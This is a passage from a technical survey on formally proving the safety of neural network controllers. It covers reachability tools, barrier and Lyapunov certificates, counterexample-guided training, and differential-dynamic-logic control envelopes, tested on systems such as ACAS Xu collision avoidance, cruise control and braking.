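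All of these networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Tools that analyze networks in isolation can handle much larger ones, but a closed-loop tool has to bound the network again at every step. The cart-pole benchmark updates its controller every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 times. CORA verified this benchmark only after reducing each starting range to 40% of its length, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools failed because the updates are so frequent.

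Between the last two competitions, the tools improved mostly in speed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes five tools on the same 12 benchmarks. The four that returned in 2026 proved and refuted essentially the same properties, though JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14. CLIPPER, which did not take part in 2026, proved six of the eight true properties in discrete-time versions of the 2025 benchmarks, more than any other tool in its comparison. No tool in that comparison could prove the other two, the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft. One of those tools, CORA, proves the continuous-time quadrotor in 33 seconds, but replacing the differential equation with discrete steps creates a different closed loop.

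### Faster analysis, and analysis during training

Most of these tools work offline, on a controller that is already finished. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, which runs the whole cycle on a GPU and is fast enough to use while a robot plans its next move. DiffReach restricts the polynomial in each Taylor model to a linear or nearly linear form. This loses some precision, but it gives the model a fixed size and suits the matrix operations that GPUs perform quickly. The restriction also lets CROWN's output feed directly into the Taylor model. Some earlier tools reduced the set to a box at this point in every cycle, losing the relations between variables.

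On a simulated swarm of six linked quadrotors with 72 state variables, DiffReach computed 100 steps in 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. In the position variables, its sets were on average 1.37 times the size of the region that 100,000 simulated runs covered. Simulation can only underestimate the true set, so the real excess is smaller. Splitting helped more in some tests than in others. In one test, using eight pieces cut the volume of the result from 92 to 28 and raised the computing time only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. For a ten-joint arm with 40 state variables, using 512 pieces narrowed the horizontal range of the arm's tip only from 0.84 to 0.74, while simulated runs covered 0.48.

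DiffReach is also differentiable, so it can calculate how the size of the reachable set changes with each network weight. Training can then penalise large sets as well as poor tracking. Shen and Chou found that this produced much tighter sets but slightly worse performance. Long horizons remained difficult. When they followed a quadrotor controller for five times the usual period, 42% of the test cases ended with infinite bounds, and splitting reduced this to 24%.

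### From proved cells to an envelope

A reachability tool checks one starting set at a time. To build an envelope, an engineer covers the region of interest with small cells, runs the analysis from each, and keeps the cells it proves safe. Their union is a safety envelope for the stated time, because every state in it belongs to a cell proved safe. The edge of the envelope depends on the cell size. In the running example, the exact limit for eight steps is 6.16. Cells of width 0.5 give an envelope that ends at 6, since the next cell contains some unsafe starting states. Cells of width 0.125 extend it to 6.125.

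Tran and colleagues produced an early map of this kind for an emergency braking system. A network trained by reinforcement learning brakes a simulated car for a stationary obstacle. A second network converts the braking command and the current speed into an acceleration. Earlier methods based on intervals and polyhedra treated those two inputs as unrelated, and their sets became too large to be useful after two steps. Star sets preserved the relation between the inputs. For each ten-metre band of distance, the researchers raised the starting speed until the proof failed. The table compares some of the resulting speed limits with the highest speed at which full braking from the near end of the band would still stop the car before the obstacle, using their estimate of v²/25 for the stopping distance.

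| Distance to obstacle (m) | Highest proved speed (m/s) | Limit under full braking (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 4 | 15.8 |
| 30–40 | 8 | 27.4 |
| 50–60 | 15 | 35.4 |
| 70–80 | 21 | 41.8 |
| 90–100 | 26 | 47.4 |

The proved envelope is far smaller than the region in which some controller could stop the car. Part of the gap probably comes from the network, whose training penalised stopping too far from the obstacle and so discouraged early braking. Looseness in the analysis may also contribute, since the search stopped at the first speed it could not prove safe, whether or not that speed was dangerous.

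The ACAS Xu map is much larger. The intruder can first appear anywhere on a circle of radius 8,000 feet around the ownship. A single box around that circle would include the collision zone at its centre, so Clavière and colleagues divided the circle into 629 arcs and the intruder's heading into 316 ranges, making 198,764 cells. When they could not prove a cell safe, they split it into eight and tried again, up to twice. After about 12 days, they had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe, for two aircraft flying at the same altitude with fixed initial speeds. The share fell to about 75% when the intruder approached from the front left or front right. The remaining cells are undecided.

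The time limit matters most when the system could still become unsafe after it expires. For ACAS Xu the limit was 20 seconds, and a cell counted as proved only if the intruder had left the circle by then, so the proof covers the whole encounter. The braking proofs cover 50 steps, or 3.3 seconds. In one simulated run from 97 metres at 25.6 m/s, the car took 8.5 seconds to stop, so a 3.3-second proof would end with the car still moving. Tran and colleagues partly made up for this by requiring that full braking could still prevent a collision at every step, including the last, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the network will brake hard enough afterwards.

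A finite-time envelope also applies only to the state at the start of the time horizon. In the running example, a run that starts at x = 6 reaches 7.49 after five steps. The original proof still covers the next three steps, but 7.49 is outside the eight-step envelope, so there is no proof for a new eight-step horizon starting there. A longer horizon extends the guarantee but still leaves it with a time limit. Removing the limit requires a proof based on an invariant set, such as the range from −4 to 4, where the linear bounds showed that every state moves to between −3.8 and 3.8.

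## Proving that the system never leaves a region

Splitting the range from −4 to 4 at −1 and 1, where the network in the running example changes formula, proves its invariance without linear bounds:

| x | Network's output | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| −4 to −1 | 1 | 1.2x + 1, between −3.8 and −0.2 |
| −1 to 1 | −x | 0.2x, between −0.2 and 0.2 |
| 1 to 4 | −1 | 1.2x − 1, between 0.2 and 3.8 |

From any state in the range, the next state is also in the range, so checking one step proves that a system that starts there never leaves. Errors cannot build up as they do in reachability analysis, because the proof doesn't require computing a second step.

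When a system has several state variables, a suitable region is rarely a box. Engineers describe the region with a certificate function, which assigns one number to each state. The region contains the states whose number is on the safe side of a threshold. To prove that the system never leaves it, they show that the change in this number satisfies an inequality as the system moves.

### Barrier functions

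A barrier function B is zero or positive inside the region and negative outside it. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) requires the region to contain every starting state, contain no unsafe state, and be invariant. In discrete time, invariance means that B(x_next) ≥ 0 whenever B(x) ≥ 0. Safety follows by induction because B starts at zero or above, no step can make it negative, and it is negative at every unsafe state.

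For the running example, B(x) = 4 − |x| describes the region from −4 to 4. Since |x_next| is at most 3.8, B(x_next) is at least 0.2. A disturbance of up to 0.2 per step therefore cannot push the state out of the region, and neither can a change of up to 0.2 in the network's output.

In continuous time there is no next state, so the condition concerns the rate at which B changes. If the closed loop follows x′ = f(x), that rate is B′ = ∇B · f(x), where the gradient ∇B lists the slope of B in each state variable. A common condition is B′ ≥ −αB throughout the region, for some positive constant α. B can then fall no faster than αB, a limit that shrinks as B approaches zero. If B starts above zero, this condition keeps it there, because the product e^(αt)B changes at the rate e^(αt)(B′ + αB), which is never negative. B at time t is therefore at least e^(−αt) times its starting value.

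*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) checks this condition for the best available action in each state. A function that passes is a control barrier function, which, like a viability kernel, describes what the best possible controller could do. A proof about a given network must use the network's own output instead of the best action.

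### Lyapunov functions and level sets

A Lyapunov function V proves that the system stays in a region and also settles at a target. If the target is at 0, V must be zero there and positive everywhere else. V must also decrease as the system moves from any state in some checked region X other than the target. This means V(x_next) < V(x) in discrete time, or ∇V · f(x) < 0 in continuous time.

The envelope is a level set, meaning all the states in X where V is at most some number c. X may not be an envelope, since a state near its edge can step outside while V falls. Ledesma Martin and Pauli give a short proof for discrete time. They choose c below c*, the smallest value of V among the states outside X that the system could reach from X in one step. V does not rise in a step from the level set, so it is still at most c at the next state. Since c is below c*, the next state must be in X, and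 therefore in the level set.

V also approaches zero. For any positive value below c, the drop in V per step has a positive minimum over the states where V lies between that value and c, because V and the system's equations are continuous and this set of states is closed and bounded. V therefore falls below that value after enough steps, and it stays below because it never increases.

V(x) = |x| is a Lyapunov function for the running example on |x| < 5, because every state in that region except the target moves closer to zero. Every level set |x| ≤ c with c below 5 is therefore an envelope. Together, these level sets fill the region of attraction found earlier, |x| < 5, so no other Lyapunov function could cover more states.

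A badly shaped function certifies a smaller region for the same system. Let V(x) be x for positive states and −2x for negative ones. The state never changes sign in this example, so this V also falls everywhere between −5 and 5. But V is 5 at x = 5 and 10 at x = −5, so a level set that stays inside the checked region must have c below 5. It covers only the states between −2.5 and 5, which leaves out a quarter of the true region.

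Ledesma Martin and Pauli measured this effect on their pendulum by training their network with rounder level curves several times, each time with a different limit on how far the curves could depart from circles. The proved area was 1,511 with the tightest limit and 232 with the loosest. On their other problem, a vehicle following a circular path, a plain quadratic function did better than the neural networks. It proved an average area of 55.8 after they enlarged the checked region, compared with 24.2 for the best neural network.

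A tool can find the largest c that works by bisection, raising c when a proof succeeds and lowering it when one fails. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) does this for systems with disturbances, starting from the smallest value of V on the edge of the training box.

### What changes in continuous time

A continuously moving state can leave a level set only by crossing its edge. If V is falling everywhere on the edge, no state can leave. The two-stage training method of Li and colleagues, which produced the very large regions mentioned earlier, uses this fact. Its verifier checks only the band of states where V lies between two numbers c₁ and c₂. If V falls throughout the band, both level sets are invariant, and every state in the larger one enters the smaller one in finite time. Where the larger set touches the edge of the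 checked domain, the motion must also point inwards. A very thin band is enough to prove invariance alone. This shortcut fails in discrete time because a single step can jump over the band.

To account for disturbances, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, add to ∇V · f(x) the fastest increase in V that any allowed disturbance could cause, and require the sum to be negative. They require this only outside a small ball around the target, because a continuing disturbance stops the system from coming to rest. They prove that the system settles into a neighbourhood of the target.

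### Training a candidate and searching for counterexamples

There is no general method for constructing a certificate function for a nonlinear system, so the usual approach is to train a neural network as a candidate and then check it. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) traces the popularity of this approach to Chang and colleagues (2019), who trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together and used a solver to look for violations.

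*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) describes a typical loop for a controller that is already trained. A learner samples states from the domain and trains a network V on them. The training loss penalises a nonzero V at the target, a negative V elsewhere, and any sample where V rises. A verifier then checks the conditions over the whole continuous domain. If any states violate them, the learner adds those states to its training data and trains again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violation exists. One pass on a pendulum with a neural network controller returned 15 counterexamples spread over the domain, which gives the learner more information than the single counterexample that some older verifiers return.

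Only the final check has to be trustworthy, because a candidate that passes it is equally good whether it came from a lucky guess or careful training.

The loop may also never end. If the domain in the running example includes x = 5, every candidate V fails, because a state that starts at 5 stays there and V can't decrease. The designer then has to shrink the domain or change the controller, since training V further won't help. Many methods therefore train the controller and the certificate function together. Ledesma Martin and Pauli report that joint training from random weights often fails, so they first train the controller to imitate a standard linear one. They also use network structures that make V positive by design, which leaves only the decrease to prove. Their best structure passed the verifier on the first attempt in all five pendulum runs, while an ordinary ReLU network needed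 5.4 rounds on average.

On the cart-pole problem, where a cart balances a pole, Li and colleagues found that the region of attraction filled less than 1% of the training domain. Almost all random samples therefore fall outside it, and the learner gets little information about the inside. The first stage of their two-stage method uses a theorem by Zubov, which describes a function that is 0 at the target, stays below 1 throughout the region of attraction, and approaches 1 at its boundary. One way to build such a function is to add up the state's distance from the target over an entire run. The total is finite if the run settles quickly enough and infinite if it never settles, and a squashing function maps it to the range from 0 to 1. Training V towards this function gives a running estimate of the boundary, so the learner can draw samples from both sides of it.

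The second stage is the counterexample loop. On cart-pole, the loop never produced a controller that worked even in simulation without the first stage. After the first stage alone, all the sampled runs converged, but the verifier could not verify any of the candidates. A controller can therefore work in every simulated run while the function meant to certify it is still wrong. With both stages, every candidate passed verification.

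### Solvers and branch and bound

The oldest of the common checking methods uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The formula describes a state in the domain, away from the target, where V does not fall. If the solver establishes that no such state exists, the condition is proved. For plants with polynomial equations, a solver such as Z3 can decide this exactly. When the equations include sines or exponentials, most researchers use dReal, which works to a numerical tolerance. If dReal finds no violation, the condition is still proved, but a violation it reports may only be a state that comes close to violating the condition.

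Branch and bound uses the linear bounds from the previous section to compute an upper bound on ∇V · f(x) over a small piece of the domain. If the bound is negative, the piece is verified. Otherwise, the verifier splits it. The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues shows how to pose the problem for a band of V values by requiring that, at every state, V is below c₁, above c₂, or falling.

Linear bounds cannot represent ∇V · f(x), because it is a product of two quantities that both vary with the state. Vertovec and colleagues therefore use the McCormick relaxation. If a is at least a₁ and b is at least b₁, then (a − a₁)(b − b₁) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives ab ≥ a₁b + b₁a − a₁b₁. The right-hand side is linear in a and b. Their method bounds the gradient of the certificate function in this way, layer by layer, and then bounds the product of that gradient with the plant's equations.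 It divides the domain into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents and splits the undecided ones along their longest edge.

They tested it on six problems with two to four state variables, using a consumer graphics card. All six certificate functions passed:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Pieces examined | Linear bounds | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
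| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

The amount of computation depends more on the problem than on the size of the network. With the same two layers of 64 neurons, verification required between 1,432 and 3 million pieces. Most of the splitting happened where B or the invariance condition was close to zero, so a function with more slack also takes less computation to verify.

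Li and colleagues' two-stage method achieved an even larger speedup over dReal. On a two-variable oscillator, dReal took almost 11 hours and their extended version of α,β-CROWN took 3.9 seconds. Part of the speedup comes from avoiding bisection. When the verifier finds a counterexample, it moves c₁ or c₂ to exclude that state and continues, because everything it has already proved remains valid for the narrower band. Wei and colleagues tighten the bounds differently. They train networks with a built-in limit on steepness, derive limits on the second and third derivatives from it, and use these to bound the curvature that linear methods ignore.

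### Certificate functions with kinks

A ReLU certificate function has no gradient at its kinks. For example, V(x) = |x|, which is the ReLU network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has slope −1 below zero, slope 1 above zero, and no slope at zero. Some earlier verifiers assigned the ReLU a slope at the kink, which Ren and colleagues consider not rigorous enough to prove invariance.

On each flat piece of the network, B has a constant gradient w. The region where B ≥ 0 is invariant if and only if w · f(x) ≥ 0 at every point x of the region's edge, for every piece that contains a stretch of the edge around that point, where f(x) is the system's velocity. This result assumes that the region has a regular shape, without isolated points or bare lines. For example, take the diamond |x| + |y| ≤ 1, with B = 1 − |x| − |y|. Two pieces meet at the corner (1, 0), with gradients (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). The velocity there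 has to satisfy the condition for both gradients, so to stay in the diamond the system must move left at least as fast as it moves up or down.

An earlier exact condition required checking every combination of pieces that meet, which is 2^n − 1 for n pieces. The new condition requires at most n checks. The algorithm starts from one safe point and one unsafe point, halves the distance between them until it locates the edge, and then follows the edge from piece to piece. Because the condition is exact, a violation proves that the region is not invariant. Violating a condition that is only sufficient would not prove this.

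Ren and colleagues checked 24 trained barrier functions on four systems with two to six state variables. They proved 17 correct and 7 wrong. All 7 wrong functions had seemed plausible after training, so the final check is necessary. Running time rose steeply with the number of state variables. A function with 32 neurons took 3.9 seconds on a two-variable system, while one with only 20 neurons took five and a half hours on a six-variable system.

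Hyperlyve applies the same idea to Lyapunov functions, but the verifier must check every flat piece in the domain, not only those along an edge. A linear function is smallest at a corner, so checking that V is positive means evaluating it at the corners of each piece. To check that V decreases, the verifier only has to bound the plant's equations, with the controller included, because the gradient of V is constant within a piece. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that both checks are co-NP-complete, so in the worst case they are as hard as proving that a ReLU network has no counterexample. In practice the number of pieces is often manageable, and the program listed 6.4 million pieces of one eight-input network in under 16 minutes.

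The table gives some of their times for finding and proving a Lyapunov function. FOSSIL and LyZNet are tools built on dReal.

| System | State variables | Neural network controller | FOSSIL | LyZNet | Two-stage method | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | yes | 703 s | 318 s | 595 s | 11 s |
| Lorenz equations | 3 | no | over 1 h | 251 s | 425 s | 43 s |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | yes | over 1 h | over 1 h | error | 3,194 s |
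| Epidemic model | 5 | no | 112 s | – | – | 10 s |
| Epidemic model | 10 | no | over 1 h | – | – | 77 s |

The ten-variable result is impressive, but it is weak evidence about controllers because the epidemic model has none. The largest system with a neural network controller in this comparison is the robot arm, which has four variables, each ranging over about ±0.39. It took most of the permitted hour. The tools also prove slightly different things. FOSSIL and Hyperlyve check the conditions over a given box, while the other two find a region of attraction. To turn Hyperlyve's result into an envelope, an engineer still has to pick a level set that fits inside the box.

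### Failures close to the target

Many proofs leave out a small region around the target. The decrease in V shrinks to zero at the target, so it is smaller than the error in the verifier's bounds when the state is close enough to the target. In the running example, |x| falls by 0.8|x| per step when the state is within 1 of zero. A verifier whose bounds are off by 0.01 cannot prove any decrease for states within 0.0125 of zero, even though the controller does move them closer to zero.

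Yarbrough and colleagues put the size of this hole at about 0.01 for LyZNet, 0.0001 for FOSSIL and 0.000001 for Hyperlyve. Hyperlyve's hole is smaller because the tool doesn't have to bound the gradient of V. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) presents a method that proves the conditions at every state of the domain, including those near the target.

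The hole around the target matters less for a safety envelope than for stability. In continuous time, behavior near the target cannot affect whether a state crosses the outer edge. In discrete time, the proof must also show that a state in the hole cannot jump out of the envelope in one step, which is usually easy. In the running example, a state within 0.0125 of zero moves to within 0.0025 of zero in one step, so it stays inside the envelope.

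But a real fault can go undetected inside the hole. If the network's output at the target is slightly wrong, the target is not a resting point, and the state drifts away from it. Li and colleagues report this error in two earlier methods for continuous time, including the one by Chang and colleagues, and conclude that both methods' convergence guarantees are unsound. Li and colleagues' controller avoids the error because its formula subtracts the network's output at the target and adds the correct action.

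### How many state variables a proof can handle

Dimension is still the main obstacle. Li and colleagues applied the same training method to systems of increasing size and had to settle for weaker evidence as they went:

| System | State variables | Evidence | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, path tracking and two others | 2 | Proof of all conditions in the band | 3 to 4 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Proof of all conditions in the band | 21 hours |
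| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | Proof that one level set is invariant | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | A million sampled runs, all converging | – |

For the six-variable quadrotor, the method's region is 150,000 times larger than earlier ones. A gradient-based search found no counterexamples in it, but the proof covers only a smaller level set and shows that states stay in that set, not that they converge. The largest gain in a fully proved region is for cart-pole, where the volume rose about 330 times, from 0.93 to 306. For the twelve-variable quadrotor, longer searches often found states where V rises, although every sampled run converged.

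*Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) gives a more optimistic range of six to twelve state variables for counterexample-guided training with exact verification. Some of the work it cites uses discrete-time methods, which compare V at two states and so avoid the product of V's gradient and the system's dynamics that makes continuous time hard. Some of this work also replaces the plant with a neural network trained to imitate it. The 2026 network verification competition described by Ladner and colleagues includes a similar benchmark, where a small ReLU network replaces a quadrotor's equations. This suits the verifiers because the whole loop then consists of ReLU nodes and linear steps, but the proof applies only to the imitation. Extending it to the quadrotor requires a bound on the difference between the two.

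For large systems made of similar parts, several certificate functions may work better than one. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give each robot or vehicle its own Lyapunov function, whose rate of change can depend on its neighbours' values. With two vehicles, the conditions might be V₁′ ≤ −2V₁ + V₂ and V₂′ ≤ V₁ − 2V₂. Either value may rise for a while if the other is large, but adding the conditions shows that the total falls at a rate of at least V₁ + V₂, so both approach zero. A similar set of barrier functions keeps the vehicles apart.

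Each of these functions takes only a few inputs, however many vehicles there are. Zhou and colleagues also transfer controllers and certificate functions from a small group to a larger one with the same local structure. They tested the approach on groups of robots and lines of vehicles. The requirement is stricter, however, because every vehicle has to satisfy its own inequality, and a group can be safe as a whole even when some of these inequalities fail.

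## Proving a set of safe actions first and checking the network against it

The methods in the previous section search for a certificate function that fits one plant and one network together. A two-part method handles them separately. An engineer first proves that the plant stays safe for all time under any controller that obeys a control envelope, and then checks that the network obeys it. This check covers a single pass through the network from input to output, so an open-loop verifier can do it, and errors cannot build up from step to step.

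In the running example, the control envelope for the region from −5 to 5 permits any u between −1 and 1 that keeps 1.2x + u in the region. A controller that obeys this rule keeps the state in the region forever, because every step ends in a state where the rule applies again. Checking the network against the envelope takes three cases. For x between 1 and 5, the network outputs −1 and the next state lies between 0.2 and 5. For x between −1 and 1, the network outputs −x and the next state is 0.2x. The negative side mirrors the positive one. Separating the two proofs saves no work for a plant this simple, but it becomes useful when the plant follows differential equations and the controller reacts late.

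### A logic for controlled motion

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a formal language for proofs about programs that control physical systems. Quesel and colleagues, in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, explain its main parts. An engineer writes the controller and the plant as one program, in which differential equations are statements like any other:

| Notation | Meaning |
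|---|---|
| x := e | Set x to the value of e |
| x := ∗ | Set x to any number |
| ?Q | Continue only if Q is true |
| α; β | Run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| α∗ | Run α any number of times, including zero |
| {x′ = f(x) & Q} | Let x follow the equation for any length of time while Q stays true |
| [α]P | P is true after every possible run of α |

Safety statements usually have the form

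start → [(ctrl; plant)∗] safe

In words, if the system starts in a permitted state, it is safe after any number of control cycles. The differential equation may stop at any moment, so this guarantee also covers the time between control decisions. Because ctrl allows choices, it is a control envelope rather than a single controller, and one proof covers every controller that makes only those choices.

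To prove a statement about a loop, the engineer supplies an invariant, a formula that must meet the same three requirements as the region of a barrier function. If the differential equation has a polynomial solution, the prover substitutes it. Otherwise the proof uses the direction of motion, much as a barrier function does. Both methods produce statements about real numbers, which quantifier elimination can decide, although its worst-case running time is doubly exponential. The current prover for dL is KeYmaera X. Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers* that the soundness of its proofs depends on a core of only about 2,000 lines of code.

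### The rule for a car that reacts late

The car from earlier is at distance d from a wall and travelling at speed v. It can brake at rate B and accelerate at up to A, and its controller decides what to do at least once every T seconds. The invariant is the stopping condition from earlier, d ≥ v²/(2B), which full braking always preserves.

Accelerating is safe only if the car can still stop after accelerating for the whole of T. In that time it covers vT + AT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + AT, from which it needs another (v + AT)²/(2B) to stop. The rule is therefore

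d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

Expanding the square gives v²/(2B) + AvT/B + A²T²/(2B) for the last term. The extra terms are A/B times the distance covered while accelerating, so the rule becomes

d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv)

With v = 20 m/s, A = 2 m/s², B = 6 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the car needs 33.3 + 2.7 = 36.0 m, where the extra 2.7 m allows for the delay. If the controller ignored the delay and accelerated 34 m from the wall, then 0.1 seconds later the car would be 31.99 m away, travelling at 20.2 m/s, and would need 34.0 m to stop. A fixed safety margin would not solve the problem, because the extra distance grows with speed, reaching 5.3 m at 40 m/s.

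The right-hand side of the rule increases with T, so a controller that runs early is also safe. The proof keeps A, B and T as symbols, so it holds for all positive values of them. Kabra and colleagues use the same rule for their train, but with > instead of ≥ so that the train stops before the limit rather than exactly at it.

### From the envelope to a question about the network

After a control envelope is proved, a particular network must still be checked against it. Teuber and colleagues do this with a method called VerSAILLE (Verifiably Safe AI via Logically Linked Envelopes), which starts from a finished dL proof and its invariant. ModelPlex, a tool that also generates runtime monitors, converts the envelope into a condition in ordinary arithmetic that relates the current state to the chosen action. The verifier then searches for an input where the invariant holds and the condition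 fails.

For the car, suppose the network outputs an acceleration a between −6 and 2. The search is for a distance and speed with d ≥ v²/12 for which

d < 0.1v + 0.005a + (v + 0.1a)²/12

A car that stops within the cycle needs a separate case. The query contains no differential equation or step count because the dL proof already covers the motion.

The soundness theorem states that if a sound verifier finds no such input, the closed loop with the network is safe for unlimited time from every permitted starting state. To prove this, Teuber and colleagues define a dL program, called the network's mirror, that behaves exactly like the network. They then use induction over control cycles. If the invariant holds at the start of a cycle, the network's action satisfies the condition, so the envelope permits it. The next state is therefore one the envelope could have led to, so the invariant still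 holds. Nobody has to write out the mirror or reason about it in the prover. The theorem covers networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and many other activation functions, but the implementation handles only ReLU.

An engineer can also limit the check to the range of inputs on which the network was trained. The guarantee then covers only runs that stay within that range.

A failed check is weaker evidence of danger than a successful check is of safety. In the running example, a network that output 0 at x = 4.9 would break the rule, since the next state would be 5.88. But if the system always starts between −1 and 1 and the network is otherwise unchanged, the state never gets near 4.9. The envelope may also forbid harmless actions. Showing that a counterexample leads to an accident therefore requires tracing the plant's motion.

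### Polynomial conditions and linear verifiers

The condition for the car contains v², va and a², but most network verifiers accept only linear inequalities. They also require a simple list of input conditions, whereas dL proofs produce nested combinations of "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues address both problems with an algorithm called Mosaic.

Mosaic first encloses each curved boundary between straight lines. For speeds between 10 and 20 m/s, for example, the stopping distance v²/12 lies between 2.5v − 18.75 and 2.5v − 16.67. A distance above the upper line is enough to stop in, and one below the lower line is not. The strip between them, about 2 m wide, stays undecided.

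The algorithm then divides the input space into non-overlapping tiles and collects all the unsafe outputs for each tile into one linear query. A standard verifier can answer that query without analysing the same inputs repeatedly. For one of the collision avoidance networks, expanding the formula directly would allow up to 39 trillion combinations of linear conditions, whereas Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries.

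Some of the verifier's counterexamples exist only because of the straight-line approximation. A ReLU network computes a single linear formula on each region of its input space, and Mosaic uses this to remove the false counterexamples. It extends each counterexample to the whole region around it, replaces the network with that region's formula, and uses an SMT solver to check whether any point there violates the original polynomial condition. The solver's problem has one variable per network input, regardless of how many nodes the network has. Because this check is exact, Mosaic is complete as well as sound for ReLU networks.

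### Cruise control and an airship

Teuber and colleagues implemented the method in a tool called N3V and tested it on an adaptive cruise control that follows a car moving at constant speed. A network with four layers of 64 nodes chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes. They retrained it twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions where N3V had found counterexamples. The new network passed the check everywhere except at distances below 0.08, where an emergency brake could take over.

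With one approximation setting, N3V checked the retrained network in 124 seconds. NNV, a closed-loop reachability tool, took 711 seconds to prove that the system stays safe for 0.1 seconds when it starts from 0.009% of the states. Three other closed-loop tools gave no conclusive result for those states. The comparison favors N3V somewhat because the times exclude finding and proving the control envelope, but it still shows the benefit of not having to track the plant's state over time during verification.

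In another test, a network steered an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind. It completed 30,000 simulated time steps without a crash, but N3V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The simulator drew the turbulence at random, and the dangerous sequences of gusts almost never occurred. The dL model allowed any sequence within the wind limits.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied the method to driving in a single highway lane, where the other car can also speed up or brake. Their envelope allows the reaction time and braking power to vary within limits. They found numerous counterexamples for two networks trained in the simulator supplied with the problem. They also found that the simulator did not match the written specification, so the networks had been trained on a different problem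 from the one in the proof.

### Collision avoidance with a level intruder

The largest test concerned a system related to ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend. It uses a separate network for each previous advisory, each with six hidden layers of 45 nodes, or 270 ReLUs. Jeannin and colleagues had already proved a control envelope for this kind of system in dL, so Teuber and colleagues could reuse it.

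They assumed that the intruder flies level. Within that limit they checked every relative height up to 8,000 feet, every vertical speed of the ownship up to 100 feet per second, and every time to a possible collision between 6 and 40 seconds. Two of the eight networks passed:

| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Counterexample regions | Time to first counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
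| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | – | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 0.04 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 0.08 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 0.97 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 0.36 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 1.39 h |
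| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 0.53 h |

For the unsafe networks, most of the running time went into listing every counterexample region. A designer can use these regions for retraining or to decide where a fallback should take over. Each region is a flat piece of the network that contains a violation, and these pieces vary in size, so the number of regions does not measure how unsafe a network is.

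At least some of the violations are real dangers. In one encounter, the pilot is already climbing at 1,500 feet per minute when the network's advisory is to descend at the same rate. A near mid-air collision follows six seconds later, although a different advisory would have avoided it.

The two successful proofs cover only level intruders. A less thorough search with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples for both networks. Each new advisory also determines which network runs next, so an encounter can pass from a network proved safe to an unsafe one. The complete system therefore has no proof of safety, even for level intruders.

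Teuber and colleagues also left out the advisory "clear of conflict", as Jeannin and colleagues had done. Every other advisory limits the pilot's vertical speed and requires a minimum acceleration towards that limit, so the model can predict where the aircraft will go. Clear of conflict sets no such limits, so a proof that included it would have to show that the aircraft remains safe whatever the pilot does until the next advisory.

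Because of this exclusion, the proofs show that the two networks give no unsafe instructions, but not that they give an instruction whenever one is needed. A network that always reported clear of conflict would pass the check without preventing any collisions. The results also include no network for the case where the previous advisory was clear of conflict, which is the normal situation before an alert.

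An earlier study of a simplified system suggests why simulation can miss such faults. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues divided the possible states into 23.2 million cubes. In 185,000 of them, the aircraft's next action could determine whether a collision was still avoidable. A small network passed the check in only 21,400 of these critical cubes, and over 90% of the rest contained a counterexample. Yet only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters entered a critical cube.

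### A controller for antibiotic doses

Vancomycert, the vancomycin study by Sirman and colleagues, follows the same two-part plan without dL. Its plant proof is in Rocq, a general-purpose proof assistant. In the model, a dose D raises the concentration of the drug in the blood after time t by

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

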